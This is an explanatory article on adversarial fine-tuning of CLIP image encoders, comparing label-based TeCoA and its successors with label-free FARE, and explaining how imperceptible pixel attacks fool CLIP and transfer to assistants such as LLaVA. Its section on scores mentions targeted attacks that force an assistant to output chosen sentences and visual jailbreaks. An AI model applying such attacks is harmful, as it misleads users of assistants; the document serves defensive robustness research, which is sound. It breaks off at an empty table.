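# Supervised versus unsupervised adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP vision encoders

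## CLIP, adversarial images and the assistants built on CLIP

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a neural network that OpenAI released in 2021. It has two encoders, one for images and one for text, that turn their inputs into vectors called embeddings. The embeddings share one space, in which a picture and a sentence that describes it are close together. Developers use CLIP to classify images and use its image encoder as the visual part of vision-language assistants, which are language models that accept pictures along with text.

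Because of a serious weakness in the image encoder, an attacker can change the pixels of a photograph too slightly for anyone to notice and make CLIP put it in the wrong category, or make an assistant built on CLIP describe something that is not there. One remedy is adversarial fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on attacked images. The two main methods are TeCoA, which trains the encoder to match attacked images with the correct class names, and FARE, which trains it to give an attacked image the embedding that the original encoder gave the clean one. FARE requires no labels. Part of the dispute over the two methods arises because an assistant uses a different output from the encoder than a classifier does.

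### How CLIP classifies an image

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. Each training step embeds a batch of N pairs (they used 32,768) and computes the similarity of every image to every text. Training raises the similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N mismatched ones. To do this, it trains the model to identify each image's caption among the N texts in the batch, and each caption's image among the N images.

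The similarity of two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them, cos(u, v) = ⟨u, v⟩ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖). It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, and it does not depend on their lengths.

To classify an image, a user writes one sentence per category, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the category whose sentence lies closest to the image. Write φ for the image encoder, ψ for the text encoder and tₖ for the sentence (the prompt) that names class k. The probability that CLIP assigns to class k for an image x is then

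p(k | x) = exp(s · cos(φ(x), ψ(tₖ))) / Σⱼ exp(s · cos(φ(x), ψ(tⱼ)))

where s is a scale factor that CLIP learned in training and that Radford and colleagues capped at 100.

Suppose a photograph of a dog has cosine similarities of 0.27 to "a photo of a dog", 0.24 to "a photo of a cat" and 0.18 to "a photo of a car". These figures are invented but realistic in size. *OpenFlamingo* (Gao, Awadalla and colleagues, 2023) reports that LAION-2B, a large web dataset, contains only pairs that a CLIP model scored at 0.28 or more. With s = 100, the three scores become 27, 24 and 18, and the formula gives 95.2% for dog, 4.7% for cat and about 0.01% for car. A difference of 0.03 in cosine similarity therefore gives odds of twenty to one for dog over cat. If an attacker swaps the first two similarities, by moving each of them 0.03, the model gives "cat" a probability of 95%.

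The wording of the prompt has some effect on accuracy. A bare class name can be ambiguous (ImageNet, the standard benchmark of 1,000 categories, includes both construction cranes and the birds), and the captions in CLIP's training data were mostly full sentences. On ImageNet, Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points by writing "A photo of a {label}." instead of the label alone, and another 3.5 by averaging the text embeddings of 80 different prompts. Without training on any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled pictures, their best model reached 76.2% accuracy, equal to the original ResNet-50, an image classifier that had trained on them. Zero-shot transfer here means performance on datasets and classes that played no part in the training in question. CLIP's zero-shot performance was uneven, and the same model did poorly at classifying satellite images, detecting tumours in tissue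 samples and counting objects. The robustness benchmarks also include datasets of satellite images and tissue samples.

### What counts as an adversarial image

An adversarial image is one that someone has altered slightly to make a model err. Researchers set a radius ε and allow the attacker to change each pixel value by at most ε. For an image x with true class y, an altered image z is adversarial if it is a valid image, stays within this limit (‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε), and the class with the highest cosine similarity to z is no longer y.

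Pixel values run from 0 to 255 in each of three colour channels, so perturbation sizes are written as fractions of 255. A perturbation of 1/255 can change a value of 120 to 119 or 121. This is the smallest change an ordinary image file can record, and it is invisible. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), who introduced FARE in *Robust CLIP*, judge perturbations of 2/255 completely imperceptible and think a user could notice 4/255 when paying close attention. At 16/255, a value of 120 can become anything from 104 to 136. A viewer usually sees grain or blotches over smooth areas such as sky and skin, but the subject of the picture remains obvious.

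Such small changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. The attacker chooses the direction of each change so that the effects add up, whereas the effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out.

The original CLIP has no resistance to this kind of attack. Schlarmann and colleagues tested ViT-L/14, the version of CLIP that most assistants use, on ImageNet and 13 other datasets. On unaltered images, its accuracy was 74.9% on ImageNet and averaged 73.1% on the others. Attacks with a radius of 2/255 reduced both figures to 0.0%. A smaller CLIP model's average over the 13 datasets dropped from 64.1% to 0.3% at a radius of only 1/255. *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (Mao, Geng and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced TeCoA, had already reported that imperceptible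 perturbations significantly reduce CLIP's accuracy on new tasks.

These are white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the model's weights and can compute with them. This assumption is realistic for CLIP because OpenAI published the weights.

### Adversarial training

The standard defence is to train on attacked images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that nearly all later work uses, a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

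min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, δ for the perturbation, E for the average over the training data and L for the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse. In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the perturbation that makes the loss largest. In the outer minimization, the defender looks for weights that keep even that loss small. The formula does not specify what L measures, and TeCoA and FARE share this min-max structure but use different losses.

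For their more strongly trained encoders, Schlarmann and colleagues used batches of 128 images, a radius of 4/255, and ten attack steps of 1/255 each. Each update begins with the attack, during which the weights stay fixed. At each step, backpropagation gives the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value, and the sign of that gradient determines whether the value moves up or down by 1/255 to increase the loss. Any value that ends up more than 4/255 from the original, or outside the valid range, is reset to the nearest permitted value. A value that started at 120/255 might rise to 124/255 in four steps and stay there, or fall again when the gradient changes sign. After ten steps, the attack has produced the worst image it could find, though a worse one may exist. The optimiser then computes the loss on the attacked images and adjusts the weights θ slightly to reduce it. The next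 batch is attacked afresh using the updated weights.

Each batch therefore requires about eleven gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training. This is practical for fine-tuning because two passes over ImageNet at eleven computations per image come to about 28 million, or about 0.2% of the 12.8 billion in CLIP's original training (32 passes over 400 million images). Schlarmann and colleagues give the same percentage for their own runs.

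If the inner maximum in adversarial training is small, the loss is small for every permitted perturbation. But the inner problem has many local maxima, and no practical method is certain to find the highest, so training against the worst image found may not protect against the worst one that exists. Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the maxima, though far apart, had very similar loss values, with no extreme outliers. They concluded that a model that withstands this attack should withstand any other gradient-based attack. This was a conjecture with good experimental support on two small image datasets, and it held up better for training models than for testing them.

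Three attacks recur in the literature on robust CLIP encoders:

- **PGD** (projected gradient descent) is the procedure just described, repeated steps along the sign of the gradient with a return to the permitted range after each.
- **APGD** (Auto-PGD) starts with large steps, halves the step size whenever progress stalls, and resumes from the best image found so far, so that the user has only the number of iterations to choose.
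- **AutoAttack** combines two versions of APGD with two attacks of a different design, one of which needs no gradients and works only by querying the model.

The last two come from *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), which found that PGD with a fixed step size can make a model look much more robust than it is. The usual cross-entropy loss is a second source of error, because its gradient shrinks to practically zero when a classifier is almost certain of the right answer, leaving the attack without a useful direction. On one published defence, dividing the model's output scores by a constant restored the gradient and gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers and got lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported in nearly every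 case, by more than ten points for 13 of the models. They proposed it as a minimum test for new defences, which seems right. Evaluations of robust CLIP encoders often run only part of AutoAttack. Schlarmann and colleagues, for instance, use its two APGD components for classification and a separate pipeline of repeated APGD runs for assistants.

### How an assistant uses the encoder

Researchers most often test robust encoders on two open assistants, LLaVA and OpenFlamingo. Both use a frozen CLIP image encoder, whose weights did not change while the rest of the system learned to work with it.

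LLaVA has the simpler design. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) joined CLIP ViT-L/14 to the language model Vicuna through a single trainable matrix. The later LLaVA-1.5, presented in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), takes images at 336 × 336 pixels and uses a small two-layer network as the connector instead. The encoder divides the image into a grid of 576 patches and produces one vector per patch (*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, 2024). The connector converts each vector into the format of a word embedding. The language model then receives these 576 "visual tokens" together with the user's words and writes its answer from the whole sequence. The first of two training stages updated only the connector, using roughly 600,000 captioned images. The second updated the connector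 and the language model together, using example conversations about images.

OpenFlamingo is an open reproduction of DeepMind's Flamingo, and Gao and colleagues kept the language model frozen too. A trainable module, the Perceiver resampler, condenses any number of patch vectors into a fixed number of tokens. The language model receives these tokens through extra cross-attention layers inserted between its own layers (before every fourth one in the 9-billion-parameter version), not as part of the text sequence.

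Neither system uses the vector that CLIP compares with prompts. For classification, CLIP reduces the image to one vector, projects it into the shared space and divides it by its length. LLaVA takes the patch vectors from the second-last layer and leaves their lengths unchanged. On a set of science questions, Liu and colleagues scored 90.92% with the second-last layer and 89.96% with the last, perhaps because the last layer focuses more on the whole image and less on local detail. Because LLaVA uses different vectors from those CLIP uses for classification, fine-tuning could leave every CLIP classification unchanged and still alter the vectors that LLaVA's connector learned to interpret.

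Assistants that reuse the same encoder also share its vulnerabilities. An attacker with access to the whole assistant can compute gradients from the words of the answer back through the language model, the connector and the encoder to the pixels, and apply APGD as if the assistant were a classifier. Often the attacker does not need that access. Schlarmann and colleagues made adversarial images against OpenFlamingo at 4/255 and showed them to LLaVA, whose caption quality score (CIDEr, explained below) fell from 115.5 on unaltered images to 25.5. Images made against LLaVA lowered OpenFlamingo's score from 79.7 to 8.3. The two assistants have different language models and connectors, but both use CLIP. The transfer is incomplete, since a direct attack on LLaVA lowered its score to 3.1, so the other components also affect how well an attack works. Still, an attacker could prepare images on an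 open model and use them against a closed product with the same encoder.

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, also locate the weakness mainly in the encoder. They found that strong random transformations of the image, unknown to the attacker, restored much of an undefended assistant's performance. This is weaker evidence than the transfer of attacks between assistants, because such transformations would disrupt a perturbation whichever component it exploited.

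### The scores

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when an attacker may change each image within a stated radius. No attack is exhaustive, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound that a better attack could lower. It is also subject to sampling error. Attacks are slow, and Schlarmann and colleagues ran theirs on 1,000 images per dataset. At that sample size, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a one-point lead on a single dataset means very little.

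CIDEr, which Vedantam and colleagues introduced in 2015, is the usual score for captions. It counts the words and short phrases that a generated caption shares with several human captions of the same image. Phrases that are rare across the dataset get more weight, so matching "pepperoni pizza" adds more to the score than matching "on a table". CIDEr is not a percentage, and good systems exceed 100 on COCO, the most common caption dataset. LLaVA, for example, scores 115.5.

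VQA (visual question answering) accuracy measures how well short answers to questions about an image match human answers. In the standard version, ten people answer each question, and a reply earns full credit if it exactly matches the answers of at least three of them. Both scores also have robust versions, which are computed on attacked images, and higher is better for these too.

The attack success rate measures how often an attacker gets a particular result, so lower is better. Its meaning depends on what counts as success. In one experiment by Schlarmann and colleagues, the attacker wanted LLaVA to output a chosen sentence, such as advice to sell one's stocks, and an attempt succeeded only if the exact sentence appeared in the answer. With the original CLIP encoder and a radius of 2/255, all 150 attempts succeeded. For visual jailbreaks, which are images that get an assistant to comply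 with harmful requests, the rate is the share of harmful requests the assistant complies with. Assistants comply with some such requests even when the image is unaltered, so a jailbreak rate is informative only when compared with the rate without an attack.

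## The case for fine-tuning with class labels

An attack makes CLIP misclassify an image by moving the image's embedding closer to a wrong sentence than to the right one, so the attacker needs the sentences as well as the image. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) explains that the usual attack raises a loss computed from the similarity between the image and a hand-written template such as "A photo of a {label}". The argument for supervised fine-tuning is that if attacks on a zero-shot classifier use text, text should guide the defence. The most direct such defence is to train the image encoder until attacked images stay close to the sentences that describe them.

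### Text in place of a classification layer

Adversarial training of a pretrained network usually begins with a new classification layer on top of the encoder, with one row of weights per class. Training then updates the layer and the encoder together, using one-hot targets (1 for the correct class and 0 for every other). Because the layer can adapt to wherever the encoder puts pictures of dogs, nothing keeps CLIP's embeddings of those pictures near its embedding of "a photo of a dog". After training, the encoder may be robust on ImageNet through its new layer, but a user who wants to classify aircraft or flowers has to compare images with sentences, and their embeddings no longer match. Xu and Sun (2025), in *Navigating the Trade-off*, a review of eight papers, report that standard adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet made CLIP more robust there but almost completely destroyed its ability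 to generalise to 15 other datasets.

TeCoA, short for text-guided contrastive adversarial training, does without the new layer. It compares the attacked image with the text embeddings of the class names, which come from CLIP's own frozen text encoder. In the notation already used for CLIP's predictions, with y for the correct class, the loss is

L(x + δ, y) = −log [ exp(s · cos(φ(x + δ), ψ(t_y))) / Σₖ exp(s · cos(φ(x + δ), ψ(tₖ))) ]

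The fraction is the probability that CLIP assigns to the correct class, so the loss is standard cross-entropy, despite being called "contrastive". Unlike in an ordinary classifier, the final layer's weights are text embeddings that stay fixed during training.

Many papers write the scale factor s, about 100, as division by a temperature τ = 1/100. Without this scaling, an attack like the one below would barely change the loss, and the encoder would have almost nothing to learn from. For the photograph with similarities of 0.27 to "dog", 0.24 to "cat" and 0.18 to "car", an attack that swaps the first two similarities raises the loss from 0.05 to 3.05 with s = 100, but only from 1.06 to 1.09 with s = 1. With 1,000 classes and s = 1, even a similarity of 1 to the right sentence and −1 to all the others would give the right class a probability of only 0.7%.

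The gradient shows what the loss does to an embedding. Write u for the image embedding and vₖ for the text embedding of class k, all scaled to length 1, and pₖ for the probability that the model currently gives class k. The loss falls fastest when u moves in the direction

s · (v_y − Σₖ pₖ vₖ)

This push is towards the correct sentence and away from the others in proportion to their current probabilities. If an attack has made CLIP assign 95% probability to "cat" for an image of a dog, the push is almost exactly away from "cat" and towards "dog". Sentences outside the list of training classes have no effect on the push.

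Before training starts, the text encoder embeds each of the 1,000 class names, placed in a template such as "This is a photo of a {}", and these vectors stay fixed. Each training step uses a batch of labelled ImageNet pictures. Cui, Guan and colleagues (2026) used batches of 256 when they retrained this family of methods in *AGFT*. The attack first shifts every colour value at random by up to 1/255, then takes two PGD steps of 1/255 each to increase the loss. The permitted range is only 2/255 wide, so two steps can move a value from one edge to the other. The optimiser then adjusts the image encoder to reduce the same loss on the attacked images. Each image requires three gradient computations, compared with eleven in a ten-step recipe.

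### The original experiments

The first TeCoA encoder was a ViT-B/32, a CLIP model whose image encoder has 86 million parameters, compared with 307 million in the ViT-L/14 that most assistants use. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) lists the other settings: a radius of 1/255, two attack steps, and ten epochs (passes over the training set) with the SGD optimiser. *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* reports that robustness rose by an average of more than 31 points over the original CLIP, across ImageNet and 15 datasets not used in training. Cui and colleagues found a similar gain when they repeated the training, with average robust accuracy over 15 datasets, including ImageNet, rising from 6.2% to 38.5%.

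The same experiments compared fine-tuning, which changes the encoder's weights, with visual prompt tuning, which keeps them fixed and learns a small addition to the input, such as extra pixels or tokens. Prompt tuning worked better without text in the loss, and fine-tuning worked better with it. This is probably because changing more weights does more damage when the loss ignores the text encoder, but helps when the loss includes text embeddings.

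*Language-Driven Anchors for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2023), which proposed another text-guided method, objected early on that TeCoA had been shown to work only against "extremely tiny adversarial noise". The objection is fair to the original experiments. In the reproduction by Cui and colleagues, an encoder trained at 1/255 kept only 6.8% robust accuracy at 4/255. But this limit comes more from the training recipe than from the loss, which works at any radius. The recipe also had other weaknesses. Schlarmann and colleagues retrained TeCoA on the same ViT-B/32 at the same radius, with ten attack steps, two epochs and the AdamW optimiser, and their version clearly beat the original checkpoint on ImageNet and other datasets. Comparisons with the original encoder therefore understate what class labels can do and make other methods look better than they should.

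### The overfitting objection

The main objection to TeCoA is that it ties the encoder to the classes it trained on. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy somewhat, so a decline alone would be weak evidence of this. In the reproduction by Cui and colleagues, however, TeCoA raised clean accuracy on ImageNet, its training dataset, from 59.5% to 63.5%, while accuracy fell from 83.6% to 56.2% on Food101, a dataset of dishes, and from 54.1% to 33.9% on Stanford Cars. The gain on the training classes, together with the large losses on other classes, shows that the encoder overfitted.

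This is unsurprising given the loss. ImageNet has classes such as "sports car" and "convertible", while Stanford Cars labels each car by make, model and year. No sentence in the training list depends on the details that separate one year's model from the next, so the encoder can discard them without raising the loss, and doing so lowers the loss if an attacker can exploit them.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) developed the method in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* in response to this objection. They trained on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 100,000 small pictures in 200 classes. TeCoA's average clean accuracy over 16 datasets was 13 points below the original CLIP's. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean pictures lost 5 points, so a good part of the damage comes from fine-tuning on a narrow dataset, even without attacks. Adversarial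 fine-tuning also changed the weights more than ordinary fine-tuning did, but this is weaker evidence because a network's weights can change a lot without harming its outputs.

Overfitting to labels cannot explain every failure of this kind. *Hierarchically Robust Zero shot Vision language Models* (2026) tested robust encoders on ImageNet's superclasses, the categories one level broader than the original classes, and found that TeCoA and Wang and colleagues' method did poorly. The paper attributes this to training on attacks derived from the narrower classes. But FARE also did poorly, even though its training attacks use no classes.

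### What the successors add

PMG-AFT, the method of Wang and colleagues, keeps TeCoA's loss and adds two terms:

L = L_robust + α · L_general + β · L_clean

L_robust is the TeCoA loss. L_general compares the encoder in training with a frozen copy of the original, penalising the difference between the probabilities over the class names computed from their outputs for the attacked image. L_clean penalises the difference between the predictions of the encoder in training for the attacked and clean versions of an image. L_general and L_clean both measure the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Neither uses the labels. Wang and colleagues set α and β to 1.

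In an ablation, adding guidance from the original model (L_general) to TeCoA raised average clean accuracy from 47.0% to 58.3%, but robust accuracy only from 27.0% to 28.4%. Also adding L_clean, which does not involve the original model, raised robust accuracy to 32.0% and lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points. L_general therefore mostly restores clean accuracy, while most of the extra robustness comes from L_clean.

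L_general has an odd design, because its teacher, the frozen original encoder, receives the attacked image and has no defence against it. The two encoders are identical at the start of training, so an attack that fools one also fools the other. The teacher's guidance presumably improves later, as the attacks come to exploit weaknesses that only the new encoder has. Another test in the same paper matched the encoders' internal features instead of their predictions and got worse results on both measures (53.0% clean and 24.5% robust at best). FARE also matches features, but this result is only weak evidence against it, because the test's teacher also saw the attacked image, whereas FARE's target is the original encoder's embedding of the clean image, which is a much better guide.

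TGA-ZSR, which Yu, Zhang and Xu published in 2024, also uses the original model, but supervises an intermediate quantity, a text-guided attention map that scores each image patch by how well it matches the text. As Xu and Sun describe the idea behind the method, a successful attack often shifts this map so that the highest-scoring patches no longer show the object. One term of the loss penalises the squared distance between the new encoder's map for the attacked image and the original encoder's map for the clean one. Another penalises the squared distance between the two encoders' maps for the clean image, to protect accuracy on clean images. The maps require an encoder that works on patches, so the method does not apply to CLIP's ResNet versions.

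It is doubtful that these constraints reduce overfitting. When Cui and colleagues trained the competing methods on ImageNet, PMG-AFT behaved as its design would suggest, with clean accuracy ten points lower than TeCoA's on ImageNet but two points higher on average. TGA-ZSR reached 71.0% on ImageNet, far above the original CLIP, but its average was lower than TeCoA's. The comparison may be unfair to TGA-ZSR, whose inventors had trained it only on Tiny-ImageNet. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* notes that the same set-up does worse on the full dataset.

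Dong, Koniusz and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Zero-Shot Vision Language Models by Subspaces Alignment*, left the original image encoder out of the loss and tried to broaden the training examples. They noticed that TeCoA's robustness falls off faster on augmented test images (automatically altered copies) than on unaltered ones, which suggests that matching single images to single sentences does not generalise well even within ImageNet. Using a single sentence template is also a weakness. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* likewise argues that similarity to one sentence often fails to capture how well an image and text match. Dong and colleagues replace each image with a group of 21, the original and 20 augmented copies, and each class sentence with 21 paraphrases ("This is a picture of a lion", "This is an image of a lion").

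To compare a group of images with a group of sentences, they compute the covariance matrix Σ of each group's embeddings, which records the directions in which the group varies, and scale it so that its eigenvalues sum to 1. They then apply

ψ(Σ) = I − (I − Σ)^η

where I is the identity matrix and η a whole number (this ψ has nothing to do with the text encoder). The operation turns an eigenvalue λ into 1 − (1 − λ)^η. With η = 20, for example, a direction that holds 30% of the variation gets a weight of 0.999, and one that holds 0.1% gets 0.02. What remains is close to a plain record of which directions matter, a subspace, and the distance between two groups is the distance between their records. Training brings the image group closer to the sentences of its own class and pushes it away from those of other classes and from negations such as "This is not a photo of a lion". A further term,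 which ignores the labels, pulls attacked groups of images and sentences towards the clean ones. The attack itself uses one shared perturbation for all 21 images, which costs almost no robustness compared with 21 separate ones and cuts the time per epoch from 243 minutes to 96.

In their ablation, the groups alone, without the negations, the extra alignment term or the intermediate steps of the attack, gave about half of the total improvement over TeCoA. Increasing the number of copies from 5 to 50 raised robust accuracy by only 1.1 points and nearly tripled the training time. The method is at least partly convincing as an answer to overfitting, since clean accuracy improved on most of the unseen datasets and the method doesn't use the original encoder's outputs. The size of the improvement is less certain. On the same 15 datasets, with the same model and radius, Dong and colleagues measured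 an average clean accuracy of 52.6% for TeCoA, while Cui and colleagues measured 56.9%. This gap is larger than many of the differences between methods.

### Supervision without labels

Unlike earlier text-guided methods, AGFT needs only a list of class names, not a label for each image. Cui and colleagues use the original encoder's predictions for the clean image as the target for the attacked one. For the dog photograph, TeCoA's target is 100% "dog", so any probability assigned to "cat" counts as an error. The original CLIP's prediction is 95.2% "dog", 4.7% "cat" and almost nothing for "car", and an encoder that reproduces it retains the information that dogs look more like cats than like cars.

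AGFT also softens the target. The target predictions use a scale of 72 instead of 100, which changes the example to 89.5% "dog" and 10.3% "cat". The encoder in training uses a scale of 180, so to match the target it must shrink the differences between its cosine similarities to 72/180, or 40%, of what they were. The published measurements agree almost exactly. In the original CLIP, the best-matching sentence is 0.075 more similar to the image than the average sentence is. In AGFT's encoder, the difference is 0.029, or 39% of that.

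Most of the benefit comes from dropping the labels. With CLIP's original scale and no softening, AGFT averaged 61.0% clean and 45.1% robust accuracy, and tuning both scales raised these to 61.4% and 46.6%. TeCoA averaged 56.9% and 38.5%, though its disadvantage in robustness shrinks from 8.1 to 5.8 points under the stronger AutoAttack. AGFT's predictions also stay closer to the original CLIP's. Cui and colleagues found that the two models' five most probable classes for each clean image overlapped by 62% on average, against 48% for TeCoA. AGFT needs one more forward pass per image, which lengthens an epoch by about a tenth, whereas PMG-AFT lengthens it by nearly half. The drawback is that AGFT's encoder inherits the original's mistakes. The original ViT-B/32 classifies 59.5% of ImageNet correctly and AGFT's encoder 60.1%, while TeCoA, which is trained on the true labels, gets 63.5%.

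Supervised methods therefore differ considerably in how they use labels and the original model.

| Method | Uses image labels | Uses outputs of the original image encoder |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | yes | no |
| PMG-AFT | yes | predictions for attacked images |
| TGA-ZSR | yes | attention maps for clean images |
| Subspace alignment | yes | no |
| AGFT | no | predictions for clean images |

All five start from CLIP's weights and use its text encoder. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) even groups PMG-AFT with FARE as methods guided by the pretrained model, PMG-AFT through its predictions and FARE through its features. The paper's own method limits how far each image's embedding may drift, based on the original text encoder's responses.

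AGFT is even closer to FARE. Both train without labels, and both teach the encoder to respond to an attacked image as the original encoder did to the clean one. But FARE copies the embedding itself, while AGFT copies only its relation to a list of sentences, which leaves the embedding free to move. It does move, and the average similarity between a clean image and its best-matching sentence drops from 0.29 in the original CLIP to 0.18. This doesn't harm classification, which depends only on how the sentences rank. LLaVA's connector, however, reads the encoder's vectors directly, and AGFT's loss doesn't keep them close to the ones the connector was trained on.

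## The case for preserving the original image embedding

LLaVA's connector, OpenFlamingo's resampler and CLIP's text encoder were all trained to work with the vectors that the original image encoder produces. In February 2024, Schlarmann and colleagues argued that a robust encoder should therefore give a clean image its original embedding, and give every attacked version of the image that same embedding. If training achieved this completely, the new encoder could replace the old one in any system and make that system resistant to small image changes without retraining its other components.

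### Two criticisms of TeCoA

One of Schlarmann and colleagues' two objections to TeCoA is the overfitting problem described earlier. TeCoA's loss compares images only with a fixed set of sentences, the 1,000 ImageNet class names, so it does nothing to preserve the images' similarity to any other sentence.

The other objection is that TeCoA's loss doesn't constrain the length of the embedding, because it depends only on cosine similarity. For example, doubling the embedding (3, 4), which has length 5, gives (6, 8), which points in the same direction and so has the same cosine similarity to every sentence. But the squared distance between the two vectors is (6 − 3)² + (8 − 4)² = 25, as much as the squared length of the original embedding. Fine-tuning could multiply each image's embedding by a different positive factor without changing the loss or a zero-shot classifier's answers. But an assistant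 uses the vectors without first scaling them to length 1, so its connector could receive inputs unlike any it was trained on.

Schlarmann and colleagues concede that retraining the connector could solve the length problem, but they see no easy solution to the problem of the fixed sentences. Connectors are small and take comparatively little compute to train. However, every assistant that uses the encoder would need its own connector retrained, and no connector can recover details that the encoder no longer captures.

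### The loss and the recipe

FARE stands for Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings. Its loss for an image x is

L_FARE(φ, x) = max over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(z) − φ_Org(x)‖²

where φ is the encoder in training, φ_Org a frozen copy of the original, and z any version of the image within the radius. The double bars with the square stand for the squared distance between two vectors, the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. The formula contains no label and no text.

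This single term covers both clean and attacked images. The unaltered image is one of the permitted versions, so the maximum is at least ‖φ(x) − φ_Org(x)‖². A low loss therefore means that the clean embedding has hardly moved from the original and that no attack within the radius can move it far. For an attacked image z, the loss falls fastest when the embedding moves in the direction φ_Org(x) − φ(z), straight towards the original embedding. TeCoA can push an embedding only along combinations of its class sentences, whereas FARE corrects any displacement, including a change in the embedding's length.

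During training, the attack searches for the perturbed version of the image whose embedding lies farthest from the target. It has to start from a slightly perturbed image because the two encoders are identical at first, so the distance and its gradient are both zero at x itself. Otherwise, the attack follows the ten-step PGD procedure described earlier.

Schlarmann and colleagues trained for two epochs on ImageNet, ignoring the labels. They could have used any collection of images, but chose ImageNet to keep the comparison with TeCoA fair. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the weights, rose to a peak of 0.00001 and then decayed. In a trial on the smaller ViT-B/32, a rate ten times higher made the encoder about 5 points more robust on ImageNet but lowered clean accuracy on other datasets by 4.2 points. They chose the lower rate, so FARE stays close to CLIP partly because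 of its loss and partly because of its small updates.

Label-free adversarial training predates FARE. Several groups had adapted SimCLR, a method that trains image encoders without labels or text, and *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness* (2022) had introduced DeACL, which splits training into an ordinary stage and an adversarial one. FARE added the aim of preserving an embedding that other systems already depended on.

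### What the theorem guarantees

FARE's loss concerns distances between image embeddings, while zero-shot classification depends on cosine similarities between images and sentences. Schlarmann and colleagues connect the two with a theorem. Write a for the original embedding of an image, b for its embedding after fine-tuning, and t for the embedding of any sentence. Then

|cos(b, t) − cos(a, t)| ≤ min(2/‖a‖, 2/‖b‖) · ‖b − a‖

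In words, if fine-tuning moves an image's embedding only a short distance relative to the embedding's length, the image's similarity to any sentence changes only slightly. FARE thus addresses the first criticism of TeCoA, because the sentence need not come from ImageNet or any other list.

The proof is short. A cosine similarity is the inner product of two vectors scaled to length 1, so the difference between the two similarities cannot exceed the distance between the scaled image embeddings, a/‖a‖ and b/‖b‖. That distance has two parts:

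a/‖a‖ − b/‖b‖ = (a − b)/‖a‖ + b · (1/‖a‖ − 1/‖b‖)

The first part has length ‖a − b‖/‖a‖. The second has length |‖b‖ − ‖a‖| / ‖a‖, which is also at most ‖a − b‖/‖a‖, because the lengths of two vectors never differ by more than the distance between them. Adding the two gives the bound with 2/‖a‖. Swapping a and b gives the bound with 2/‖b‖, and the smaller of the two bounds applies.

Suppose fine-tuning moves an image embedding from (3, 4) to (4, 3), and a sentence has the embedding (1, 0). The cosine similarity rises from 0.6 to 0.8, a change of 0.2. Both image embeddings have length 5 and the distance between them is √2 ≈ 1.41, so the theorem limits the change to 2/5 × 1.41 ≈ 0.57. In the doubling example, the distance is 5 and the bound is 1, but every cosine similarity stays the same. A short distance guarantees similar cosines, but the converse is false, so TeCoA's loss can't offer the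 same protection to an assistant.

A bound this loose is a weakness in practice, because CLIP often separates the right class from a wrong one by only a few hundredths, such as the 0.03 between "dog" and "cat" in the earlier example. The theorem guarantees that no similarity changes by more than 0.03 only if the embedding moves by at most 1.5% of its length. This is a good reason to minimise the distance, but only tests can establish whether the remaining distance is harmless.

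The theorem also applies to each image separately, and it gives no guarantee for an image whose embedding has moved far from the original. FARE trains only on ImageNet photographs, which look very different from satellite images. On a dataset of satellite images, FARE²'s clean accuracy is 25.4%, compared with 62.6% for the original CLIP.

The theorem also applies less directly to assistants, because they use CLIP's patch vectors, while FARE's loss uses only the image embedding. CLIP's image encoder processes the patch vectors together with an extra vector, the class token, which gathers information from them layer by layer and whose final state becomes the embedding. LLaVA uses the patch vectors from the second-to-last layer. The class token draws on those vectors in the last layer, so the loss constrains them, but only jointly, since many different sets of patch vectors could produce the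 same class token. OpenFlamingo uses the patch vectors output by the last layer, which the class token never draws on. The loss constrains these vectors only indirectly, through the earlier layers and the last-layer weights they share with the class token.

*VEAttack* (2025) finds that a perturbation aimed at the class token disturbs the patch vectors less than one aimed at them directly. FARE's training attacks all aim at the class token, so an attacker who targets the patches may find perturbations that the training never covered. Schlarmann and colleagues report that a loss over all the vectors needed more memory and computation and brought no improvement, but they give no figures. The theorem does not explain why the class token should be enough, so the case for using FARE in assistants depends on experiments with assistants.

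### How far the embeddings move

Schlarmann and colleagues measured how fine-tuning changes the embeddings of 500 images from ImageNet's validation set, which the encoders had not trained on. For each encoder, they computed the squared distance between its embedding of the clean image and the original CLIP embedding of that image. They also computed the largest squared distance from the same original embedding that 100 steps of APGD could find by perturbing the image within a radius of 4/255.

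| Encoder | Squared distance, clean image | Squared distance, attacked image |
|---|---|---|
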